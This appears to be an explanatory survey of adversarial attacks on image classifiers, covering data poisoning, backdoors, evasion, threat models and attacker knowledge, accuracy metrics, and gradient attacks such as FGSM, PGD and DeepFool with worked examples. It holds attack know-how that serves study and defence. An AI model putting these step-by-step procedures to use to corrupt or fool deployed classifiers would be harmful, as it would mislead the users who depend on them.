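# Data Poisoning and Evasion Attacks on Image Classifiers: Threat Models, Attacker Knowledge and Measured Accuracy Loss

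## How an image classifier is trained, tested and scored

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or the digit 7. Developers train it by giving a learning algorithm many labelled pictures, and the algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. An attacker can corrupt the pictures or labels used in training, which is called data poisoning, or alter a picture submitted to the finished classifier without changing the classifier itself, which is called evasion. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", which distinguishes them from accidental changes such as blur or bad lighting.

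Evasion and poisoning attacks were both studied before deep networks made them famous. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the filter tries to sort mail correctly and the spammer, who incurs a penalty for each change to a message, looks for the changes that get it through with the lowest total penalty. Poisoning goes back at least to a 2006 attack on software that writes signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) described an attack on the training data of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can find. The classifier was trained on 100 images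 to tell two handwritten digits apart, and in the runs shown, adding one crafted image raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) then showed that hardly visible changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. Many later papers date the field from this discovery, but Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call that a misconception and date it from the 2004 work on spam filters.

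### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. In the binary version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, each image and its label take up 3,073 bytes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The first byte is the label, a number from 0 to 9. The rest describe a 32 × 32 grid of pixels, with 1,024 red values followed by 1,024 green and 1,024 blue, each between 0 and 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they fall between 0 and 1, and treat the result as a vector x with m entries, where m is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

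The classifier is a function f that maps an image, represented as a vector, to one of k classes. A neural network computes this function through many layers of simple arithmetic. The last layer produces k scores, and the softmax formula turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. The scores an image receives depend on the weights w, a long list of adjustable numbers, and training means finding good values for them.

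"Good" needs a measure, and the measure is the loss: a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice for networks is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. If a network gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of being a cat, the loss on that picture is 0.11. At 1% it is 4.6. Averaging over n training images gives

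L(w) = (1/n) × Σ −log p_w(y_i | x_i)

where y_i is the label of image x_i. Developers often add a term that grows with the size of the weights, to discourage extreme solutions.

Gradient descent does the minimising. The gradient of L is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The algorithm moves every weight a small step the other way:

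w ← w − η ∇_w L(w)

The step size η is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images, and training passes over the whole collection many times. Every training image, including any that an attacker has added, therefore has some influence on the final weights.

### Training images, test images and the two points of attack

A network with enough weights can classify its training images correctly without learning much that applies to new ones. Developers therefore count its errors on a test set, which is not used in training. The gap between training and test error can be small. Two of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits made no errors on their training images and misclassified 1.54% and 1.64% of the test images. Many developers also hold back a separate validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate.

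Poisoning happens before or during training. In the CIFAR-10 file, an attacker could change the 3,072 pixel bytes of a row, change its label byte, or add rows. The test images stay clean, an assumption that *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) makes explicit. Evasion happens after training, when the weights are fixed and the attacker can change only the submitted image. Backdoor attacks combine the two, since they require altered training data and later a trigger pattern in the test image.

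The mathematics differs accordingly. For evasion, the attacker holds w fixed and looks for a change r to one image:

maximise loss(f_w(x + r), y), with the size of r at most ε

This is training turned around. The attacker differentiates the same loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights, and goes uphill. Images suit the method well because their values behave almost like continuous quantities, so a slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel. (Half a word inserted into an email is not a valid word.)

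For poisoning, the attacker chooses a set of bad training examples P, and the weights respond:

maximise L(V, w\*), where w\* are the weights that result from training on the clean data plus P

Here V is a set of clean images on which the attacker wants the classifier to fail. One optimisation is nested inside another, which Vassilev and colleagues call a bilevel problem. Judging a candidate P exactly would require retraining the classifier, which takes little computation for a support vector machine with 100 training images but a great deal for a large network. Biggio and colleagues could avoid full retraining because the solution of their support vector machine shifts smoothly as the poisoned point moves, so they could track it by computing the shift.

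### How large a change is

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, because evasion would be trivial if the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck. The limit is called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). Researchers measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into a single size. Three norms are common in this literature, and they can rank the same two changes in opposite order.

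If an attacker changes the pixel values of a four-pixel grey image from (100, 150, 200, 50) to (103, 150, 196, 50), the change is (3, 0, −4, 0).

- L0 counts the entries that changed: 2. (For colour images some papers count whole pixels, others the separate colour values.)
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 3² + 4²: 5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 4.

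Raising all four pixels of the same image by 8 gives an L0 of 4, an L2 of 16 and an L-infinity of 8. Raising only the last pixel by 120 gives an L0 of 1, with L2 and L-infinity both at 120. The second change is smaller than the first in L0 but far larger in L2 and L-infinity, so a robustness figure for one norm does not apply to another.

The most common budget for colour images is L-infinity 8/255, or about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the original bytes, each colour value may rise or fall by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. A value of 3 may only end between 0 and 11, because the result must still be a legal image. The limit applies to each value separately, and all of them may change at once, so the same L-infinity budget allows a larger L2 change on a larger image. The maximum L2 change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, for a CIFAR-10 image,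 and about 3.48 for a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values.

This budget allows up to 17 levels for each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph, which gives roughly 10^3,780 variants, too many to check one by one. Researchers instead either use an attack to search for a variant that the classifier mislabels or prove mathematically that none exists.

### The datasets

Most measurements of these attacks use a handful of public image collections. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is the easiest to classify. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, recommend it to people who want to try out learning methods "while spending minimal efforts on preprocessing". CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same number of photographs, all the same size, sorted into 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet is much larger, and its images are closer to those a practical system would process. TinyImageNet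 is a reduced version of ImageNet with 800 fewer classes, according to Activeloop, and 500 training images per class, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Held-back images | Image size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 test | 28 × 28, grey |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 test | 32 × 32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 test | 32 × 32, colour |
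| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 validation, 10,000 test | 64 × 64, colour |
| ImageNet (usual version) | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 validation | varies, often cropped to 224 × 224 |

The test labels of TinyImageNet are not public, as Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet* notes, so papers usually report accuracy on its validation images instead.

The meaning of a low accuracy score after an attack depends on the number of classes. Random guessing gets 10% right on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so a poisoned CIFAR-10 model that scores 10% does no better than guessing. Evasion can push accuracy below the guessing rate, even to zero, because the attacker alters each image separately so that the model misclassifies it.

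The effect of one poisoned image also depends on the number of training images. One image is 0.02% of a class in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and 0.2% of a class in CIFAR-100, which has 500. Biggio and colleagues got their large effect by adding one poisoned image to 100 clean ones drawn from MNIST's 60,000. Their result is valid for a small linear classifier but is a poor guide to what one image does to a network trained on the full set.

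### The scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack can alter each image within a stated budget. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy without the attack minus accuracy with it, in percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim, and is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt.

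Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 95% on 10,000 test images, so it gets 9,500 right and 500 wrong. An evasion attack then makes it misclassify 9,000 of the images it had right. The model now gets 500 images right, so its robust accuracy is 5% and the accuracy drop is 90 percentage points. The success rate of this same attack depends on which images are counted. It is 94.7% if the 9,000 new errors are divided by the 9,500 images that the model had right, and 90% if they are divided by all 10,000. It is 95% if every image that ends up wrong counts as a success, including the 500 that were wrong from the start.

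The success rate depends on the attacker's aim as well as on the denominator. If the attacker wanted every image classified as "ostrich", and only 3,000 of the 9,000 flipped images were given that label, the success rate for that aim would be 31.6%, but robust accuracy would still be 5%.

A poisoning attack can have a high success rate while barely changing clean accuracy. Suppose an attacker wants the retrained model to misclassify one particular test image, and manages it without changing any other prediction. The success rate is 100%, one out of one, but on a test set of 10,000 images clean accuracy falls only from 95.00% to 94.99%. That drop is too small to notice in overall accuracy, because sampling error alone is about 0.2 points at this level, and training the same network twice from different random starting weights can easily shift the score by more. A success rate from a single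 target is also weak evidence about the method, so a convincing experiment repeats the attack on many targets and reports how many attempts succeeded.

For evasion, the accuracy drop is the difference between one model's accuracy on the original test images and on altered versions of them. For poisoning, it is the difference in accuracy between a model trained on clean data and one trained on poisoned data, both tested on the same images. The clean model must be properly trained, because a weak baseline makes the damage from poisoning look smaller. Krizhevsky lists early CIFAR-10 results for one type of convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time. Its test error was 18%, or 11% when the training set included modified copies of its images. Much better models now exist, but these results show a difference of seven percentage points that came from how the network was trained,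 without any attack.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the quality of the attack used in the test. If an attack fails to break an image, a better one may still succeed within the same budget, so the measurement can overstate accuracy against the best possible attacker but cannot understate it. Certified accuracy can understate it, because it counts only images with a proof of safety. Testing at a single budget is also not enough to compare classifiers. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attacks of increasing strength, and sketch two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross. The one with higher clean accuracy loses it faster, so someone choosing by clean accuracy alone would pick the classifier that does worse under stronger attacks.

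Some papers instead let the attack change each image as much as necessary and report the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues did this with the two digit classifiers that had erred on under 2% of test images. They reduced accuracy on altered training images to 0%, with average changes per pixel (as a root mean square) of 0.058 and 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 15 to 17 levels out of 255. That 0% is not a robust accuracy in the sense used above, because no fixed budget applied to every image. The result does show that accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to accuracy under deliberate attack, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either of those changes, caused no errors in the same two networks.

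## What the attacker wants, controls and knows

A threat model is a description of an attacker: when they act, what they want, what they can change and what they know. Two accuracy figures measured under different threat models concern different attackers, even if the dataset and the network are the same. Biggio and Roli fit most of the description into one line:

maximise A(C′, θ), with C′ in Φ(C)

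C is the set of images the attacker starts from, and C′ is the altered set. The function A measures how well C′ serves the attacker's goal. Φ(C), which represents the attacker's capability, contains every alteration they can make, and θ represents their knowledge of the system. The timing of the attack determines whether C′ goes into the training set (poisoning) or to the finished classifier (evasion).

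### Goals

In their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the damage they do. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system give predictions that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data and need not lower accuracy. Indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers accuracy over the whole test set, is an availability breakdown. Evasion and backdoor poisoning are integrity violations, as is targeted poisoning, which changes the prediction for one or a few chosen test images.

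Evasion counts as an integrity attack even when it reduces robust accuracy to zero, because it affects only the images that the attacker alters. The classifier still labels other users' photographs as it did before. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the classifier less accurate for those users too. If accuracy drops by 40 points after such poisoning, they are already getting the extra errors, whereas a 40-point drop under evasion shows how many extra errors an attacker could cause by altering the images.

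The word "targeted" has two meanings. It usually means that the attacker wants a particular test image misclassified in work on poisoning, and that the attacker wants a particular wrong label in work on evasion. Biggio and Roli distinguish these as attack specificity (which images the attacker wants misclassified) and error specificity (which wrong labels the attacker will accept). A poisoner who wants one photograph of a dog classified as anything but a dog has a targeted attack with a generic error. If the poisoner wants every photograph classified as "ostrich", the attack is indiscriminate and the error is specific.

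An evader seeking a generic error, meaning any wrong label, maximises the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. An evader seeking a specific error, meaning a chosen wrong label, maximises the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among all the others. Within the same budget, a specific error is at least as hard to produce as a generic one, because any image given the chosen wrong label is also misclassified.

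### Capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. An attacker who controls the training data can insert or modify training images, and one who controls the test data can alter the images that a deployed model receives. Control of the model lets an attacker change its parameters directly, and control of the source code lets them change the learning algorithm, its random number generator or a library it depends on. Query access lets them submit inputs and see the predictions, as any customer of a cloud service can. The sixth, label limit, is a restriction under which the attacker can supply a training image but can't choose its label.

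In many real systems, an attacker can supply training data but cannot choose its labels. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a malware author who can get a file into a malware detector's training set, but engineers label the file. The same limit applies to photographs that annotators label by hand. Researchers call poisoning under this limit clean-label poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides poisoning into attacks that change only the labels, only the images, or both, and places most backdoor attacks in the last group.

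An attacker's capability also includes how much they can change. For evasion, this is the perturbation budget, sometimes with a limit on which pixels may change. Biggio and Roli describe how to keep a background pixel fixed during optimisation by setting its lower and upper bounds to its original value. This suits an attacker who can put stickers on a road sign but cannot change the street behind it.

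The size of a poisoning attack is the number or share of images affected, but the kind of change matters as much. Two attackers who each poison 1% of the images may differ greatly in what they can do to each one. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) separates attackers who may shift existing training points within a bound from those who may replace points with almost anything. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on image classifiers in which the attacker replaces a random fraction of the training images with altered copies that carry the attacker's chosen label. This attacker has no access to the network or its training.

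The table compares the main attack families. Unlearnable examples are training images altered so that models trained on them do badly on clean test images.

| Attack family | Training images | Training labels | Test images | Knowledge usually assumed | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No control | No control | Attacker alters each one | Anything from the final weights to query answers alone | Wrong answers on the altered images |
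| Indiscriminate poisoning | Attacker adds or alters a share | Often controlled; not in clean-label attacks | No control | Training data and learning algorithm, or a surrogate model; very little for simple label flipping | Lower accuracy for all users |
| Targeted poisoning | Attacker adds or alters a small share | Usually no control | No control, but the attacker must know the target image | Architecture or a surrogate model, and similar data | Wrong answers on one or a few chosen images |
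| Backdoor poisoning | Attacker adds or alters a share | Usually controlled; not in clean-label attacks | The trigger must appear in the image | Often little beyond some of the training data | Wrong answers whenever the trigger appears |
| Unlearnable examples | Owner alters all or most of the images to be protected | Usually no control | No control | The images themselves and a surrogate model | A model that is of little use on clean images |

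### Knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system. They may be able to query the model, but they know nothing else about how its developers trained it. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between.

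These definitions are inexact. For evasion, Vassilev and colleagues describe the white-box attacker as knowing the architecture and parameters, without mentioning training data. Yet their examples of gray-box knowledge include an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Someone who downloads a published network and computes gradients on it without having the training data therefore fits both descriptions. Evasion researchers normally call this attacker white-box, which makes sense because having the training data would not change the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. That gradient depends on the weights, the image and its label.

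Biggio and Roli list the components of knowledge separately, as θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, X the set of input features, f the learning algorithm with the loss it minimises, and w the trained parameters. A hat over a letter marks something the attacker has to replace with a stand-in:

- Perfect knowledge, or white-box: (D, X, f, w).
- Limited knowledge with surrogate data, a gray-box setting: (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The attacker knows the features and the kind of model, collects similar data and trains their own copy.
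- Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner, also gray-box: (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The attacker uses a different learning algorithm as well, either because they do not know the real one or because it is too hard to attack directly.
- Zero knowledge, or black-box: (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

Biggio and Roli point out that "zero knowledge" is an exaggeration. An attacker knows that an image classifier takes pixels as input and that a classifier of animals learned from pictures of those animals. The attacker doesn't have the exact training images but knows where to find similar ones.

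Suciu and colleagues wanted finer distinctions because attackers given the same label could differ greatly. For example, two earlier papers both assumed a black-box attacker, but the attacker knew the full feature representation in one and only the raw data in the other. In their FAIL model, they grade an attacker separately on features, algorithms, instances and leverage. Feature knowledge is the part of the input the attacker can read. Algorithm knowledge covers the type of model, the training procedure and the parameters. Instance knowledge is the overlap between the attacker's labelled data and the victim's. Leverage is the part of the input the attacker can modify, so it is a capability rather than a form of knowledge.

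Researchers grade an attacker by answering several questions. Could the developers keep some features secret? Does the attacker know the training algorithm? Do they have enough data to train a good classifier themselves? Which features can they change, and with what side effects? The last question matters more for some systems than for others. One application that Suciu and colleagues studied uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which security flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker can post as many tweets as they like but cannot edit the databases.

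The features axis applies to images too, because an attacker can know that the inputs are pixels without knowing which ones. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose camera angle the attacker does not know. They simulated this by cropping the handwritten digits available to an evader, and the evader's success rate against a small MNIST network fell from 80% to below 10%.

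Suppose a marketplace website screens uploaded photographs with a network whose architecture is public but whose weights and training images are not. The site crops each upload in an undisclosed way and stamps a logo over the bottom fifth. A seller who wants a picture of a banned item to pass has partial feature knowledge, because of the crop, and controls at most four-fifths of the picture. They can collect images similar to the training images from the site. The term "gray-box" describes this seller, but it also describes one who has all the weights and lacks only the training data, and who would find evasion far easier.

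Suciu and colleagues also used their axes to audit earlier work, checking whether each paper stated the attacker's limits on an axis and whether it tested them. For an evasion attack by Carlini and colleagues, for example, they found that the paper stated and tested algorithm knowledge but did not mention feature knowledge, and that the training instances were irrelevant. The schemes are still used outside image classification. *WAPP* (2026), on web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, defines its attacker using Biggio and Roli, FAIL and the NIST taxonomy.

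### White-box knowledge before the weights exist

A white-box evader holds the final weights and can compute exactly how any change to the image would affect the loss. A white-box poisoner acts before those weights exist. They may know every training image, the architecture, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. But training a network from scratch starts from random weights and usually takes the images in random order, so the same poisoned data can lead to many different sets of final weights. The evader can maximise the loss for the actual weights, but the best a poisoner can do is

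maximise the average over s of L(V, w_s(P)), over P

Here s is the random seed that fixes the random choices in the victim's training run, V is again the set of clean images that the attacker wants misclassified, and w_s(P) are the weights that the run would produce from the clean data plus the poisoned examples P. The attacker can simulate several runs and choose poisoned images that work in most of them, but cannot test those images on the victim's actual run. A convincing poisoning experiment therefore trains several victim models from different seeds. An evasion experiment can report on a single network, because the attacker is targeting that specific network.

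The gap is narrower in some settings. For given data, a support vector machine has essentially one best solution, so an attacker who knows the data and the training recipe can work out the weights in advance. Biggio and Roli's perfect-knowledge attacker, who knows the weights w, therefore makes sense as a poisoner of such a classifier. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished network a little further on new images, also helps the attacker, who knows the starting weights if the original network is public. An attacker who controls the source code could even fix the random seed, but would have easier ways to do damage.

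Papers on poisoning make incompatible assumptions about what the attacker knows. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes white-box poisoning as full access to the model's parameters and gradients. If the victim has yet to train the network from scratch, the attacker could only get these from a simulated run or an earlier version. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* goes further and assumes the attacker knows the parameter values at every training iteration, with the order of the training batches fixed. Few real attackers could know that much, but the assumption is harmless in that paper because it aims to prove a guarantee, and a guarantee against an attacker with this knowledge also holds against one with less.

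*SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, reserves "white-box" for attackers with full access to the weights, the training process and the data, such as someone who trains a backdoored network and releases it publicly. Under that definition, an attacker who can only insert images into part of the training data is gray-box, however well they know the architecture. The same attacker can be white-box under the general NIST definition, so comparing two "white-box" poisoning results requires checking what each attacker knew and controlled.

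### Cases that do not fit neatly

Backdoor attacks combine poisoning and evasion, and Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The attacker can know very little about the network, because they choose the trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and the network learns to respond to it during training. An evader, by contrast, has to work out which change will fool a network that is already trained.

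Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need access at test time. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who poisoned face recognition systems using physical objects, including sunglasses and earrings, as triggers. A stranger who happened to wear matching sunglasses could set off such a backdoor without the attacker being present.

Photographers who alter their pictures before posting them also count as poisoners. They control some training data, have little control over the labels, and want any model trained on the pictures to perform badly. IBM's *什么是对抗性机器学习？* describes Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool for artists whose images companies use without permission. Generative models trained on the treated images may learn false associations, such as that a cow looks like a leather purse. Unlearnable examples apply a related idea to classifiers.

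A photographer who alters their pictures to disrupt training is the "attacker" in a threat model, even though they have every right to alter the pictures and the developer who collects them may have no right to use them. The term therefore does not imply wrongdoing. The photographer is also at a technical disadvantage because they control only their own pictures and have to publish first. The developer can then study the altered images and choose a training method that cancels the alteration.

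An attacker who knows the architecture but not the defence is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues' definition of white-box includes knowledge of the defence, but other papers treat that knowledge separately. An attack designed with it is called adaptive. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which concerns models that predict numbers instead of classes, the attacker knows the training data, features, model and objective, but not the defence. The paper counts this as limited knowledge. The black-box attacker in *Divided We Fall* (2025) does not know whether a defence exists.

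Not knowing about a defence matters more to an attacker when the defence is separate from the network's weights. If the developers hardened the weights by including adversarial examples in training, an evader who has the weights already has everything they need. If the developers instead added a separate filter that rejects suspicious images, the weights contain no information about it, and an attack that beats the network may fail at the filter. Testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it is therefore a weak test. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers designed adaptive attacks against 13 published defences and got past every one.

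Adapting to a defence is harder for a poisoner than for an evader, who can study a deployed defence before submitting an image. A poisoner has to release the images first, and the developer may choose a filter afterwards. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for collections of images and captions, nevertheless assumes an attacker who knows the filter completely but can act only through the training data. That assumption is sensible for a published filter, since poisoners can read the paper and guess that some developers will use the filter.

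### Worst-case attackers and real ones

Vassilev and colleagues accept that white-box attackers have very strong powers, and justify studying them as a test against the worst case. An attacker can ignore what they know, so the best attack with full knowledge does at least as much damage as the best attack with less. A developer who measures the damage under full knowledge does not have to guess what a particular attacker will find out. This reasoning applies to the best possible attack, and a badly chosen white-box method can still do less damage than a good method that uses only queries.

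Biggio and Roli describe a case that supports worst-case testing. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear support vector machine, and they suspected that its nonlinearity made it robust. Biggio, Roli and colleagues then evaded both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's own function. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable, so the low evasion rate in their first test was due to a weak attack.

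Some researchers object that few real attackers have such knowledge. Suciu and colleagues argue that tests which overestimate the attacker give an inaccurate picture of the threat, since most security-critical systems use proprietary models. *Divided We Fall* calls white-box access unattainable in practice and suitable mainly for research and testing. That is too strong for image classifiers, because some companies may deploy a published network unchanged, and attackers can download its weights.

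Researchers can overestimate what an attacker controls as well as what the attacker knows. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) studies systems in which many participants train a shared model on their own devices. Earlier work on poisoning these systems often assumed that a fixed percentage of attackers takes part in each training round, although the server picks participants at random.

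The objection carries more weight for estimating risk than for choosing a defence. When a developer compares two defences, testing them against a strong attacker shows which one depends on secrecy. When a company decides how much to spend on protection, it also needs to know who would attack and what access they have. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method for scoring this risk. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and the answers are scaled from 0 to 1 according to how far the conditions for an attack are met. The method combines the answers with success rates from published experiments and ranks the attacks by risk. It therefore has the same limits as those experiments and omits any attackers that researchers have not thought to simulate.

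*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also doubts that practical attackers compute gradients, and some evidence from the field supports this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages that relies partly on the pages' images. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

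These attackers probably knew much less than a white-box evader. But masking part of a picture can change pixel values by far more than the usual budget of 8 levels out of 255. Standard tests assume that the attacker knows everything about the model but makes only small changes to the image. Robust accuracy measured at 8/255 therefore gives no upper bound on the damage a phisher can do by editing images.

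## Evasion with full knowledge of the model

An attacker who has a network's weights can use the gradient of the loss to work out which pixel changes will make the network fail, instead of cropping and masking images by trial and error as the phishers did. The attacks below differ mainly in how well they use that gradient.

### Two ways to state the problem

Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, describe two versions of the attacker's problem. The fixed-budget version is the problem from the first section, in which the attacker maximises loss(f_w(x + r), y) with the size of r at most ε. In the smallest-change version, the attacker looks for the nearest image that the network gets wrong:

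minimise the size of r, with f_w(x + r) ≠ y

A fixed-budget attack gives robust accuracy at one value of ε. A smallest-change attack gives a distance for each image, and the share of images whose distance exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at that budget, so the same set of distances gives the accuracy at every budget. Attackers usually cannot solve either version exactly for a deep network. A weak fixed-budget attack overstates robust accuracy, and a weak smallest-change attack overstates the distances.

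Szegedy and colleagues turned the smallest-change version into something an ordinary optimiser could handle. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they minimised

c × (L2 size of r)² + loss(f_w(x + r), t)

where t is the wrong label they wanted. A large c keeps the change small but may leave the label as it was, while a small c changes the label at the price of a needlessly large r. The attacker has to solve the problem again for several values of c to find a good compromise, which makes the method slow.

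### The linear case

A linear classifier shows why small changes can do so much. Suppose that a score s(x) = w·x + b decides between two classes, one for positive scores and the other for negative ones. A change r shifts the score by w·r, the sum of the products w_i r_i. Under an L-infinity budget each r_i lies between −ε and ε, so each product is at most ε|w_i|. The attacker reaches that maximum for every pixel value at once by moving it by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

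largest shift = ε × (|w_1| + … + |w_m|) = ε × ‖w‖₁

The sum of absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, is the L1 norm of w. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the L1 norm is 30.72, and a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.96. Each value contributes about 0.0003 on average. If the classifier converts scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a shift of 0.96 lowers the probability of the correct class from 70% to 47%, which is enough to change the label.

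Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8 levels at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, or 55 times smaller. (Clipping to legal pixel values would reduce both figures somewhat.)

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for a fixed budget, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average weight stays the same. Larger models may well have smaller weights, though, and if the L2 norm of w stays fixed instead, the shift can grow only with the square root of the number of inputs. The researchers tested the linear case on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST digits are still readable at that budget because their pixels are nearly all black or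 white.

### One gradient step, then many

Goodfellow and colleagues carried this result over to networks by treating the loss as if it were linear around the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels then takes the place of w:

r = ε × sign(∇_x loss(f_w(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the model's loss. It needs one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one training step on the image. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised a maxout network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

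FGSM is limited because it takes a single full-size step. The gradient describes the network only near the original image, so the loss may start to fall before the step reaches the edge of the budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found that on some datasets FGSM did not fool the network on every image, even with a very large ε.

Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with many small ones in their basic iterative method, or BIM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same idea with random starting points, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

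1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget, by clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the legal range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then restart from another random point. The attack succeeds if any of the runs produces an error.

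For example, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, a random start might move a red value from 100 to 105. Two upward steps would take it to 109, and the projection would bring it back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step can return the value to 106. FGSM takes only one step, so it would have left the value at 92 or 108 without correcting it.

Restarts guard against a bad starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at images that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. More steps and restarts can still lower accuracy on networks that resist attack. On an MNIST network they had trained on adversarial examples, with ε = 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step run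 of PGD, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps.

### Looking for the smallest change

PGD needs a budget before it starts. DeepFool, which is older than PGD, does without one by solving the smallest-change version directly. For a linear classifier with two classes the answer is simple geometry. The boundary is the set of images with a score of zero, and the shortest way there is a straight line at right angles to it:

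r = −s(x) × w / ‖w‖₂²

The L2 length of this change is |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂. A network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, moves the image to the approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class and moves the image towards the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final change by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary.

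An L-infinity variant reverses the linear derivation by dividing the score gap by the L1 norm of the weights. With the L1 norm of 30.72 from the example above, closing a gap of 0.48 requires moving every value by about 4 levels out of 255.

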